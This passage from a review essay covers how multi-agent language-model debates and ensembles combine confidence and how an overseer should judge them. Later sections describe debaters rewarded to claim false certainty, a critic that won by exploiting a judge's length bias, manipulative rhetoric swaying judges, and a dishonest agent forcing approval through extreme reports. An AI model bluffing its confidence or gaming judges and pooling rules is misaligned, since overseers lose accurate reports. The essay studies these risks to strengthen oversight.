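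These problems were unusually easy in one respect, because the prompt stated exactly how dependent the reports were. When Shao and colleagues later withheld those numbers and described the dependence only in words, Opus came within 0.001 of the exact probability on 319 of 998 problems and Sol on 435. With the numbers, both had done so on all 998. The prompts also came from different periods, so the comparison is imperfect, but no model could calculate an exact answer without the numbers. A real team of agents is in that position or a worse one, because nobody tells it how reliable its sources are either. Shao and colleagues suggest testing the instruction in a way that doesn't require knowing the dependence, by running the model with and without it on past cases with known outcomes and keeping it only if the Brier score improves enough to justify its cost.

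## Does discussing beliefs make agents more accurate or only more certain?

Agents that read each other's reports can learn new evidence, but they can also hear their own evidence repeated back. Perfect reasoners can tell the difference, but simpler agents may not be able to, depending on how they update.

### What perfect reasoners gain from talking

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfect Bayesian reasoners who started from the same prior can't knowingly disagree. They may have seen different evidence, but once their probabilities are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on), the two numbers must be equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that if the two reasoners take turns announcing their current probabilities, they agree after a finite number of announcements.

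Suppose two agents review a code change, starting from even odds that it is correct. Agent A's test passes, which multiplies the odds by 4, so A announces a probability of 0.80. If agent B's separate test also passes, B announces 0.94. A infers from the increase that B's test passed and also moves to 0.94. If B has run no test, it announces 0.80, and A infers that B had nothing to add. In both cases, the agents' confidence matches their evidence.

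Talking also makes perfect reasoners more accurate on average. If each test is 80% accurate, the average probability an agent assigns to the true answer rises from 0.68 to 0.76 after the exchange.

But agents can agree without using everything they know, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis pointed out. In the connector problem, both agents announce 0.5, agree immediately and learn nothing.

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give a condition under which the prediction two agents agree on does use their combined information. Alice and Bob see different features of each case and exchange only predictions. Whenever some rule using both agents' features predicts better than a constant guess, some rule using only one agent's features must do so too. The connector problem doesn't meet this condition, because a rule that uses both connector types is always right, while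 a rule that uses only one can't beat 50%.

Linear rules, which predict a weighted sum of the features, meet the condition. Such a sum can beat a constant guess only if its covariance with the outcome is positive. That covariance is the sum of the covariances for Alice's part and Bob's part, so at least one part must have a positive covariance with the outcome. That part, suitably scaled, beats the constant guess by itself.

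The argument then runs as follows:

1. Each agent learns to make predictions that no rule on its own features could improve, even among cases with the same current prediction and the same previous prediction from its partner. This is stronger than conversation calibration.
2. After enough rounds, the conversation reaches predictions that neither agent's rules can improve by much.
3. By the condition above, no rule on the combined features can improve them by much either.

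Collina and colleagues conclude that perfect Bayesians who reach agreement are at least as accurate as the best linear rule using all their information, whatever the prior. In the connector problem, the best linear rule always predicts 50%, so the guarantee holds but is useless.

Earlier work by the same group showed that calibration conditions are enough for agreement itself. In the version with learning, neither agent needs a prior or has to reason perfectly, but both have to learn the true outcome after each case. Language models in an ordinary debate get no such feedback, so nothing guarantees that their conversation will work this way.

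### When an agent hears its own evidence again

Suppose again that A has evidence worth 4 to 1 and B has none. B reads A's 0.8, has no reason to disagree, and reports 0.8 too. If A treats this as new evidence, it multiplies its odds by 4, to 16 to 1, and moves to 0.94. If B then repeats the 0.94 and A counts that as well, A's odds become 256 to 1.

| What A does with B's report | After one repetition | After two | After three |
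|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises its own evidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Averages it with its own belief | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Counts it as new evidence | 0.94 | 0.996 | 0.99998 |

A is still right only 80% of the time. The extra confidence therefore comes from adding log-odds that A has already counted, not from sharing probabilities in itself.

Language models can reason in this circular way. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) includes a debate about ancient Chinese crops in which GPT-4o-mini gives up its answer because of an argument by a LLaMA model. LLaMA then writes that this concession "further solidifies" its own answer. Yet its confidence barely changed, from 85 to 84 and back to 85. One transcript can't show how often models reason this way, or how often it affects their confidence.

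Averaging has a different weakness. When reports conflict, repeating one of them can pull the average toward it. If A reports 0.8 and another agent with an equally good test reports 0.2, their average is 0.5, which is right. If two agents without evidence then repeat A's 0.8, the average of all four is 0.65.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions*, define persuasion bias as the failure to allow for repetition in the information one hears. In their model, well-connected people have more influence than their information warrants, because others keep hearing that information through different people.

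The standard model of repeated averaging is from DeGroot (1974). In each round, agent $i$ replaces its belief with a weighted average of the beliefs it hears, including its own:

$$p_i(t+1) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, p_j(t)$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ sum to 1 for each agent and never change. If information can travel between any two agents and at least one agent gives its own belief some weight, all the agents end up with the same belief. That consensus is an average of the initial beliefs, weighted by how central each agent is.

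In a line of three agents, the middle one hears both others and the outer ones hear only the middle one. Each agent repeatedly averages its own belief with those it hears, weighting them all equally. The group's final belief is then an average of the starting beliefs, with weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Suppose only one agent has evidence and starts at 0.8, while the others start at 0.5. The group settles at 0.63 if the middle agent has the evidence and at 0.59 if an outer agent does. The right answer is 0.80 in both cases, so repeated averaging leaves the group too cautious here, especially when the evidence starts with an outer agent.

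### How networks of language models update

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues) tested DeGroot's model on networks of 20 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. Each agent's prompt specified its initial stance and how much weight to put on its own previous opinion. A separate model then scored every message on a scale from "against" to "for".

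The agents usually reached a consensus, at about the speed the theory predicts. Disagreement should halve every

$$\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

rounds, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute size, of the matrix of weights. For the three agents in a line, it is 1/2, so disagreement eventually halves every round. The measured halving times followed this formula closely.

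But the model failed to predict what the agents would agree on. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error was 0.32, and it predicted the correct final position (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, about as often as chance. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while discussions of veganism tended to end in favour. Yazici and colleagues suggest that the language model's training explains these tendencies. The topics have no correct answers, so the experiment can't measure accuracy, but it shows that copies of one language model can reach a consensus that depends little on their initial views.

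Agents that received fresh evidence and exchanged probabilities behaved more predictably. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues asked networks of 12 and 23 agents to identify a film from three candidates. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a new descriptive tag, reported its updated probabilities for the films, and then revised them after seeing its neighbours' probabilities. The researchers compared these beliefs with a model in which each agent updates on its private tag by Bayes' rule and then takes the equal-weight logarithmic pool of its own and its neighbours' beliefs.

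The agents' beliefs stayed close to the model's predictions throughout and converged on the right film, *Pulp Fiction*. This suggests that the agents didn't add their neighbours' beliefs to their own as new evidence. However, Firsova and colleagues designed the task to meet the model's assumptions, and they didn't compare the model with an alternative such as a plain average of probabilities.

The rule avoids double counting but gives separate evidence too little weight. Suppose three reviewers all hear one another, and each runs a new test in each of two rounds. All six tests pass. Averaging the log-odds gives odds of 16 to 1, but the correct odds are 4,096 to 1 if the tests are independent. The group learns only as fast as one agent working alone.

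The choice of models may matter more than the roles they are given. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) had 48 agents judge statements about what medicines treat, after seeing how many neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure. They measured consensus as the share of agents with the most common view, whether or not that view was right. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as "mathematician", barely affected how much consensus changed, but bringing in models with different specialist training affected it a lot.

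### Why a debate may leave accuracy where it was

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that debate does not improve agents' accuracy on average. It models an agent's belief as a tally. Suppose each of five identical agents starts with three marks for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. Each agent then adds all five agents' answers to its tally. On average three of those answers are right, so the tally becomes six to four, and the probability of a correct answer is still 0.6.

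In general, let the tally contain $S$ marks, a share $p_{t-1}$ of them for the right answer, and let $N$ agents answer. Then

$$E[p_t] = \frac{S\,p_{t-1} + N\,p_{t-1}}{S + N} = p_{t-1}$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The belief still changes within a single debate, rising to 0.8 if all five answers happen to be right and falling to 0.3 if all are wrong. The agents treat random variation in each other's answers as evidence, and the resulting changes cancel out across many debates.

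In this example, one round of exchange also raises the chance that two agents give the same answer from 52% to 54%, while each is still right 60% of the time. An overseer who follows the majority vote would see more agreement, but the vote would be right 66.7% of the time, down from 68.3% before the exchange, because the agents' errors now depend partly on the same random answers.

But the theorem excludes the main reason for discussion, because no agent has evidence that the others lack. The agents start with identical beliefs, everyone reads everyone else, and each answer gets the same weight whatever argument comes with it. For the two perfect reasoners with separate tests, the expected probability of the true answer rose from 0.68 to 0.76, so it was not a martingale.

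Choi and colleagues tested five copies of each of two small models on seven question sets, in debates where every agent read all the others:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did better than debating on average, but for Qwen, voting's whole lead came from two sets of mathematics questions. On the other five sets, the two-round debate was about one point ahead.

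The researchers also tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and describe it as essentially flat. It mostly was, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The reported accuracies also appear to start after the first exchange, since the paper's notation calls the initial answers round 0. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, compared with an average of 54% in round 1. If that drop is real, the first exchange made the agents considerably less accurate, which the martingale model doesn't predict.

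A measured advantage for debate over voting might partly reflect how the experiment recorded answers. Choi and colleagues show that changing how a program extracts final answers can reverse the comparison. On one set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 75% and voting 67% with an older extraction method, while voting scored 94% and debate 89% with theirs.

Debate may help more when the agents differ. In *Multi-agent decision making*, the best of twelve debate set-ups beat a simple majority vote of five different models on every question set.

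### Does it help to share confidence?

If the agents also report their confidence, a well-supported answer can have more influence than a guess. Lin and Hooi tested this on four question sets, pairing GPT-4o-mini with either LLaMA-3.1-70B or Phi-4. The models gave initial answers and then debated for two rounds. Each answer's confidence was either a stated number or a token probability, used as it was or adjusted with a calibration curve fitted to other questions.

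The table averages accuracy over the eight combinations of model pair and question set. Ranges cover the two kinds of confidence:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model alone, averaged over both models | 68.6% |
| Debate without confidence | 72.7% |
| Debate with raw confidence | 74.4–75.1% |
| Debate with calibrated confidence | 76.0–76.3% |

This comparison gives systems with confidence scores one advantage. When the models still disagreed at the end, those systems chose the more confident model's answer, while systems without scores picked at random. But the accuracy of the individual models in the final round, which doesn't depend on that choice, also rose from 72.4% without confidence to 75.6% with calibrated confidence. So most of the gain came from the models' own final answers.

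Lin and Hooi don't report whether calibrated confidence would have helped as much without any debate, but their figures allow an estimate. On one set of 2,000 questions, when GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 initially gave different answers, the correct model was the more confident one 263 times out of 394. A coin flip would have picked the correct model 197 times, so choosing by confidence gains 66 questions, or 3.3 percentage points over the two models' average accuracy.

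The same calculation for all eight combinations gives an average of about 74%, assuming the initial answers were as accurate as the models' separate answers. By this estimate, choosing the more confident initial answer is more accurate than debating without confidence, and debating with calibrated confidence is about two points better still. The exchange raised accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 points on competition mathematics, but lowered it with both model pairs on a set of long calculations. Calibration and discussion both seem to help, though how much discussion helps depends heavily on the task.

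Lin and Hooi also report some of the few direct measurements of confidence before and after a debate. They use calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For raw stated confidence, the error after the debate never exceeded that of the worse-calibrated model before it. On one set of reasoning questions, for example, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA began with errors of 19 and 25 percentage points, and the final answers had an error of 22. There is no sign in these figures that debate made the models much more overconfident.

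Calibrated stated confidence held up less well. On the same type of question, the two models had calibrated errors of 2 and 3 points before the debate, but the final answers had an error of 12. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the researchers measured the initial errors on the questions used to fit the calibration and the final errors on new ones. Calibrated token probabilities stayed accurate, with a final error below 1 point. A correction fitted to initial answers may therefore stop working after a discussion, which is a reason to check it on final answers too.

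### Can confidence break the martingale?

In the tally model, confidence helps if an agent adds a larger mark for a more confident answer. Suppose the tally is three to two in favor of the right answer, and three of the five new answers are right. If the right answers have an average confidence of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.6, the agent adds 2.4 marks for the right answer and 1.2 for the wrong one. Its belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.63. If every new answer has a confidence of 0.7, the belief stays at 0.60.

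*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves that the expected belief in the right answer then rises from round to round, provided that more confident answers are more likely to be right. Agents can meet this condition without being calibrated. If their confidence averages 0.99 in right answers and 0.90 in wrong ones, they are far too confident when wrong, but the expected belief still rises, to 0.61. If a misconception makes them more confident in a wrong answer than in the right one, debate moves them towards the wrong answer.

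The researchers trained the same two small models that Choi and colleagues had used. The training rewarded correct answers and, through a logarithmic score, accurate confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Five copies of a model then debated for five rounds. Some versions began with a more varied set of initial answers, chosen from ten candidates. These are the averages over the eight scores that the researchers report for each model:

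| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Majority vote | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Trained debate with confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Varied answers, trained without the confidence reward | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Varied answers, trained with the confidence reward | 75.1% | 70.6% |

Comparing the last two rows is the fairest test of confidence, because both versions received training and started from varied answers. The confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. The gap between ordinary debate and the best version is much larger, but it also includes the effects of the other training and the varied answers.

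The researchers also started the trained Qwen agents from the untrained agents' initial answers, to separate better discussion from better initial answers. The trained agents corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones, so training improved how they revised their answers. But the training rewarded accuracy as well as calibration, so this improvement can't be credited to calibration alone. The main results also don't include a test that pools the trained agents' calibrated beliefs without a debate, so they don't show how much of the final gain required debate.

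### How much is agreement worth after a debate?

In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio compare pooling with and without debate. They tested 30 pairs of open models, six on each of five benchmarks. One benchmark covered college-level questions, one reading comprehension and one hate speech, and two required the models to identify an author's stance. Both models in a pair answered, read each other's reasoning once and answered again. The researchers calibrated each model's confidence on separate questions, then ran the analysis both with token probabilities and with stated confidence.

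The paper's main method has two steps. Each model keeps its initial answer unless the debate has raised its log-odds by more than a threshold learned from past questions. The system then combines the two models' answers. If they agree, it adds their log-odds, so two answers with confidence 0.8 combine to give 0.94. If they disagree, it takes the more confident answer and subtracts the other answer's log-odds from its own, so 0.8 against 0.6 gives 0.73.

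The researchers tested whether the combined confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. They ranked the answers by confidence, discarded the least confident ones step by step, and averaged the accuracy of the rest. By this measure, the method beat the better single model, an ordinary debate, and a debate held only when the models disagreed. The median gain over the last of these was 2.4 points with token probabilities and 2.2 with stated confidence.

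The answers themselves improved less. On a combined measure of accuracy across answer categories, ordinary debate scored 3 to 8 points below the better single model on four benchmarks and about 4 points above it on the college-level questions. The new method scored between 0.9 points below that model and 3.4 points above it.

But the summed log-odds were overconfident, even though each model's confidence had been calibrated beforehand. The researchers therefore multiplied the sum by a discount $w$, fitted to separate questions:

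$$\text{log-odds}(p) = w\,(\ell_1 + \ell_2)$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-odds of two agreeing answers. The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases (30 pairs, two kinds of confidence and two versions of the method), with a median of 0.65. The discount lowered the main method's calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 for token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence, without changing the system's answers.

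For two agents, multiplying the sum of their log-odds by 0.65 equals multiplying the average by 1.3. This factor lies between the logarithmic pool's 1 and the multiplicative pool's 2. Two reports of 0.8 then combine to give 0.86, so agreement still raises confidence, but less than it would if the agents were independent.

If shared errors alone explained the discount, Clemen and Winkler's formula would imply an error correlation of about 0.54. Above 0.47, no number of reviewers reporting 0.8 could reach the overseer's threshold of 0.95. But the discount also corrects for overconfidence that the method itself may create. The method keeps a revised answer because the model's confidence has gone up, and this tends to select cases where the model has overestimated its chances.

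On three of the benchmarks, the discount may instead understate how much the agents' errors overlap. The formula for agreement treats every question as having one wrong answer, but the college-level questions have four options and the stance questions have three. Independent agents that are both wrong would often choose different wrong options, so their agreement should count for more. With three equally likely wrong options, two agreeing reports of 0.8 would justify a combined confidence of 0.98 rather than 0.94.

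The researchers attribute the overlap partly to the debate, but they don't report a discount fitted to the initial answers alone. Similar training might have made much the same discount necessary even before the debate.

They also tested pooling the initial answers without any debate. Their figures show almost no difference between this and the full method, although they describe it as substantially less effective. On the measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the full method had a median lead of only 0.08 points with token probabilities and 0.45 with stated confidence. Keeping the debate but using only the more confident model's answer lowered the score by 4.1 and 2.1 points. Nearly all of the improvement in confidence therefore came from pooling the two models' beliefs rather than from the debate.

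## How should an overseer judge the confidence of an ensemble or a debate?

An overseer who receives only a team's final answer and confidence can't tell how much evidence supports them. To find out, the overseer needs the agents' reports from before they talked to each other and a record of how the team's past probabilities compared with what happened.

### Collect the reports before any discussion

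Two agents whose separate tests are each 80% accurate agree on 68 of 100 typical code changes, and are right on about 94% of those. If they discuss each of the other 32 until one of them gives in, and each is equally likely to give in, they agree on all 100 changes but are right on only 80.

The overseer needs the initial reports to know that 32 of the 100 agreements are no better than a coin flip, because all 100 look the same from the final answers alone.

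Discussion works better than this if the agent with the better argument usually wins, but that doesn't always happen. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of judges deliberate about questions. In panels of similar judges, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. An overseer should therefore treat agreement reached after discussion as weaker evidence than initial agreement, unless the team's past discussions have usually ended in the right answer.

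The overseer should record each agent's sources and model along with its initial report, so that it can tell whether three reports rest on three separate tests or on one test that all three agents read.

### Score the probabilities as well as the answers

A team can be highly accurate overall and still miss most mistakes. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' Python programs. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

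A checker that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid would be right 91% of the time, less often than a program that approved everything. The checker's approval would raise the probability that the feedback was valid only from 92.5% to 94%.

The overseer should score the team's past pooled probabilities with a proper scoring rule and compare the result with the score for always reporting the base rate. A good average score can still hide errors near the threshold for action. If the overseer approves changes whose pooled probability of being safe is above 0.95, it should also count how many past changes above that threshold turned out to be safe.

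*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) shows what this check can reveal. After a debate, answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, while those with confidence of at least 0.9 were right only about 58% of the time. The agents' confidence after the debate correlated at 0.69 with their earlier confidence but only 0.10 with being right.

Stated confidence can also be too extreme to pool. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), between 78.5% and 95.6% of the confidence scores were exactly 100, depending on the model. In a debate on one set of hard arithmetic problems, agents running a Ministral model had an average confidence of 98.1 but were right 14.4% of the time. A report of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the overseer has to recalibrate such reports before using a logarithmic or multiplicative pool.

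When estimating how reliable this record is, the overseer should count each past case once, however many agents judged it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges compare pairs of responses. Depending on the type of question, treating every vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant difference in up to 28% of samples where counting each pair once did not.

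### Fit the pooling factor on some cases and test it on others

With enough past cases, the overseer can estimate how much the team's agreement should raise its confidence. It multiplies the average log-odds by a factor, choosing the one that gives the best score under a proper scoring rule on one set of labelled cases. It then tests that factor on a second set, because the factor will partly fit chance variation in the first. Splitting the cases by project or date is safer than splitting them at random, because a random split could put two changes to the same file in different sets, and they may share a fault.

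An overseer should treat reports from before and after a discussion separately. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* describes a voting method that uses past questions to learn separate weights for each agent's initial and revised answers. If the revised answers add little information to the initial ones, they can get a weight close to zero.

### Should the overseer approve the code change?

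Whether the three reports of 0.8 justify approval at the overseer's threshold of 0.95 depends on how many independent reports they are worth:

| Evidence behind the reports | Effective number | Combined odds | Probability | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate tests with independent errors | 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | Yes |
| Partly shared evidence | 1.5 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 | No |
| One test that all three agents read | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | No |

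The combined odds are 4 raised to the power of the effective number. That number comes from a formula for averaging numerical estimates, so applying it to log-odds is an approximation. But the combined probability of 0.89 is well below the 0.95 needed for approval. Approval would require an effective number of at least 2.12, which for three agents means an error correlation below about 0.21.

Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that leading models are far from this. When GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses, they were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. This gives an effective number of 1.41, which would put the three reviewers' combined probability at 0.88. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, but they were right only about 63% of the time, so a report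 of 0.8 from one of them would rarely be justified.

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised it from 1.88 to 3.83. But the larger team's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

The overseer should therefore approve the change only if its records show three separate tests and past cases suggest that such tests fail independently. If the reports provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent reports, a new test would help more than another reviewer. A separate test with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 would raise the odds from 8 to 1 to 32 to 1, a probability of 0.97. Adding more reviewers who report 0.8, with the same error correlation, could never raise the probability above 0.94.

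### How much can one mistaken or dishonest report do?

The choice of pool also determines how much power each agent has. Suppose two agents report that a change is probably safe and the third reports that it almost certainly isn't:

| Reports | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.000001 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

An agent with a weight of one-third can never move the linear pool by more than one-third. Its influence on the logarithmic pool has no such limit. If it reports 0, the pooled probability is 0 unless another agent reports 1, which Lee and colleagues call a veto. A veto is useful if the agent has found an input that crashes the program, but harmful if it has misread the code or is lying.

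*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues that extreme reports deserve the greater weight that the logarithmic pool gives them if the agents are calibrated. If one expert gives an outcome a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%, the logarithmic pool is about 3% and the linear pool about 25%. The lower figure makes sense if both experts are calibrated, because the first must have strong evidence to report 0.1%, while the second has none. But when a calibrated agent reports 0.1%, the outcome occurs only once in a thousand such reports, and few overseers have enough past cases to check that.

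On a yes/no question, an agent that can veto "safe" in the logarithmic pool by reporting a probability near 0 can also veto "unsafe" by reporting one near 1. If two agents report a 0.5 probability that the change is safe and a third reports 0.999999, the logarithmic pool gives 0.99 and the overseer approves the change. The linear pool gives 0.67. The overseer can limit the third agent's influence by treating every report above 0.99 as 0.99 and every report below 0.01 as 0.01, which would lower the logarithmic pool in this example to 0.82.

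The logarithmic pool can also hide a genuine alarm. Suppose nine agents report 0.99 and one reports 0.001. The logarithmic pool gives 0.97 and the overseer approves the change, but the linear pool gives 0.89 and the overseer holds it back. The nine confident reports also have large log-odds, and together they outweigh the single alarm.

Handling alarms separately from the pool is safer. An agent that reports a very low probability of safety could pause the approval until someone checks its reason, but could not reject the change. This works best when the reason is easy to check, such as an input that crashes the program. It also produces more false alarms. If each agent wrongly raises the alarm on 5% of safe changes, independently of the others, at least one of three agents will raise it on 14% of safe changes, and at least one of 14 agents will on 51%.

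Jain and colleagues tested a compromise that rejected a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 models objected. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed human-labelled cases to choose the threshold.

### Why debaters need not report what they believe

Some debates assign one agent to raise objections. In a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, decides which is right. In training, each debater is rewarded for convincing the judge. The researchers hoped that the truth would be easier to defend than a falsehood when an opponent is looking for mistakes.

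This reward gives the debaters no reason to state their actual confidence. If a debater that claims confidence $c$ has probability $q(c)$ of persuading the judge, its expected reward is $q(c)$, whatever it believes. If judges find confident debaters more convincing, the best strategy is to claim certainty.

Competition can cause the same problem even when a proper scoring rule ranks the agents. Suppose ten agents all believe that an event has a probability of 0.7, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If they all report 0.7, they tie and each gets a tenth of the prize. If one of them reports 0.99 instead, it has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) cites research showing that forecasters who care about their rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

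Language models can be overconfident about winning a debate even when they have no reason to bluff. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 policy debates among ten models that were current in early 2025. After each of three speeches, the models privately stated their probability of winning. Only one side can win, so calibrated models would average 50%. These models averaged 72.9% after their opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% confident of winning.

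When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence that they would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. It rose about as much, from 63.5% to 74.2%, when the opponent could see their confidence, so the overconfidence looks more like misjudgment than bluffing. Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% reduced the overconfidence, but their confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. These figures are about winning policy debates, so they don't directly measure how confident the models would be in a factual answer.

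In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward for convincing a judge, which was a weaker model. One copy of a model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and the judge decided whether each solution was right. Without a word limit, the critic's responses grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long responses. With limits of up to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did without a critic.

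The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, as training continued, accuracy held up with the critic but declined without it. A reward for winning can therefore improve answers if the rules prevent the debaters from exploiting the judge, but it doesn't turn their claims into calibrated probabilities.

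### How well do judges decide debates?

If the debaters' confidence is unreliable, the overseer depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single adviser, who argued for either the right or the wrong answer, didn't help.

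The questions had two options, so 57.6% is only moderately better than guessing, although the researchers balanced the experiment so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. A weighted vote combining several people's judgments worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues found no method of combining AI judges that significantly improved their accuracy.

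People are also sensitive to how debaters argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, needless length or logical fallacies. This shifted judgments towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study used only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so arbitrary rhetoric might have less effect. However, training a debater to win would favour whatever rhetoric is effective.

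A judge does better when it checks the critic's claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judge whether it was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. In those three pairings, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

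The critic didn't help in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge and the judge checked less once a critic was involved. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an overseer can easily test both conditions before using a debate. Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit and leaves the overseer with less discussion to sort through.

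Debate between judges may not improve accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models judged whether answers were correct, the best debate was 0.77 points less accurate than its strongest member alone. The best three-judge vote beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

### Alternatives to the pooled confidence

An overseer doesn't have to act on a pooled probability. Recent papers propose four other ways to use a team's output:

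| Method | Labelled cases needed | What the overseer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the number of votes needed for approval | To estimate error rates and correlations | Approve or reject |
| Weight votes by how well the agents' answers predict each other | None | An answer |
| Audit the reasoning where agents diverge | To train the auditor, if it needs training | An answer |
| Measure uncertainty over the whole discussion | To choose a threshold | A score that ranks answers |

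None of them directly gives the calibrated probability of safety that the overseer in the running example needs.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on fact checking, mathematics, code review and common misconceptions. They used half of the items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations between models, and chose how many approvals a team should need based on these estimates. They then tested that choice on the other half.

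The loss measure adds the rates of wrong rejections and wrong approvals, with wrong approvals weighted by their cost and by how common bad items are. A majority vote had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing a threshold that accounted for these costs but assumed independent errors reduced the loss to 52.50. Also accounting for correlations between errors reduced it to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from considering the costs, although accounting for the correlations changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases.

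Li and Hai also note that a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a split one if errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. Suppose half of all code changes are safe, and each of three agents independently approves 80% of those. Of the unsafe changes, 20% fool all three agents, and each agent independently approves 10% of the rest. A change with exactly two approvals is then safe 95% of the time, but a change with three is safe only 72% of the time. Requiring unanimity would still let through the changes that fool all three agents.

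**Predicting other agents' answers.** Researchers sometimes ask people in a group for their own answer and for how they expect others to answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which can reveal a truth that only a minority knows. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted this idea to language models. Instead of asking the models for predictions, they used the models' answers to many questions to calculate how well one model's answer predicts another's.

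In their theoretical model, the version used with people does worse than a majority vote. Their most accurate methods estimate each model's accuracy from patterns of agreement, without knowing the right answers, and give more accurate models more weight. If a question has two options and errors are independent, the ideal weight is the log-odds of a model's accuracy, so a model that is right 90% of the time counts more than five times as much as one that is right 60% of the time.

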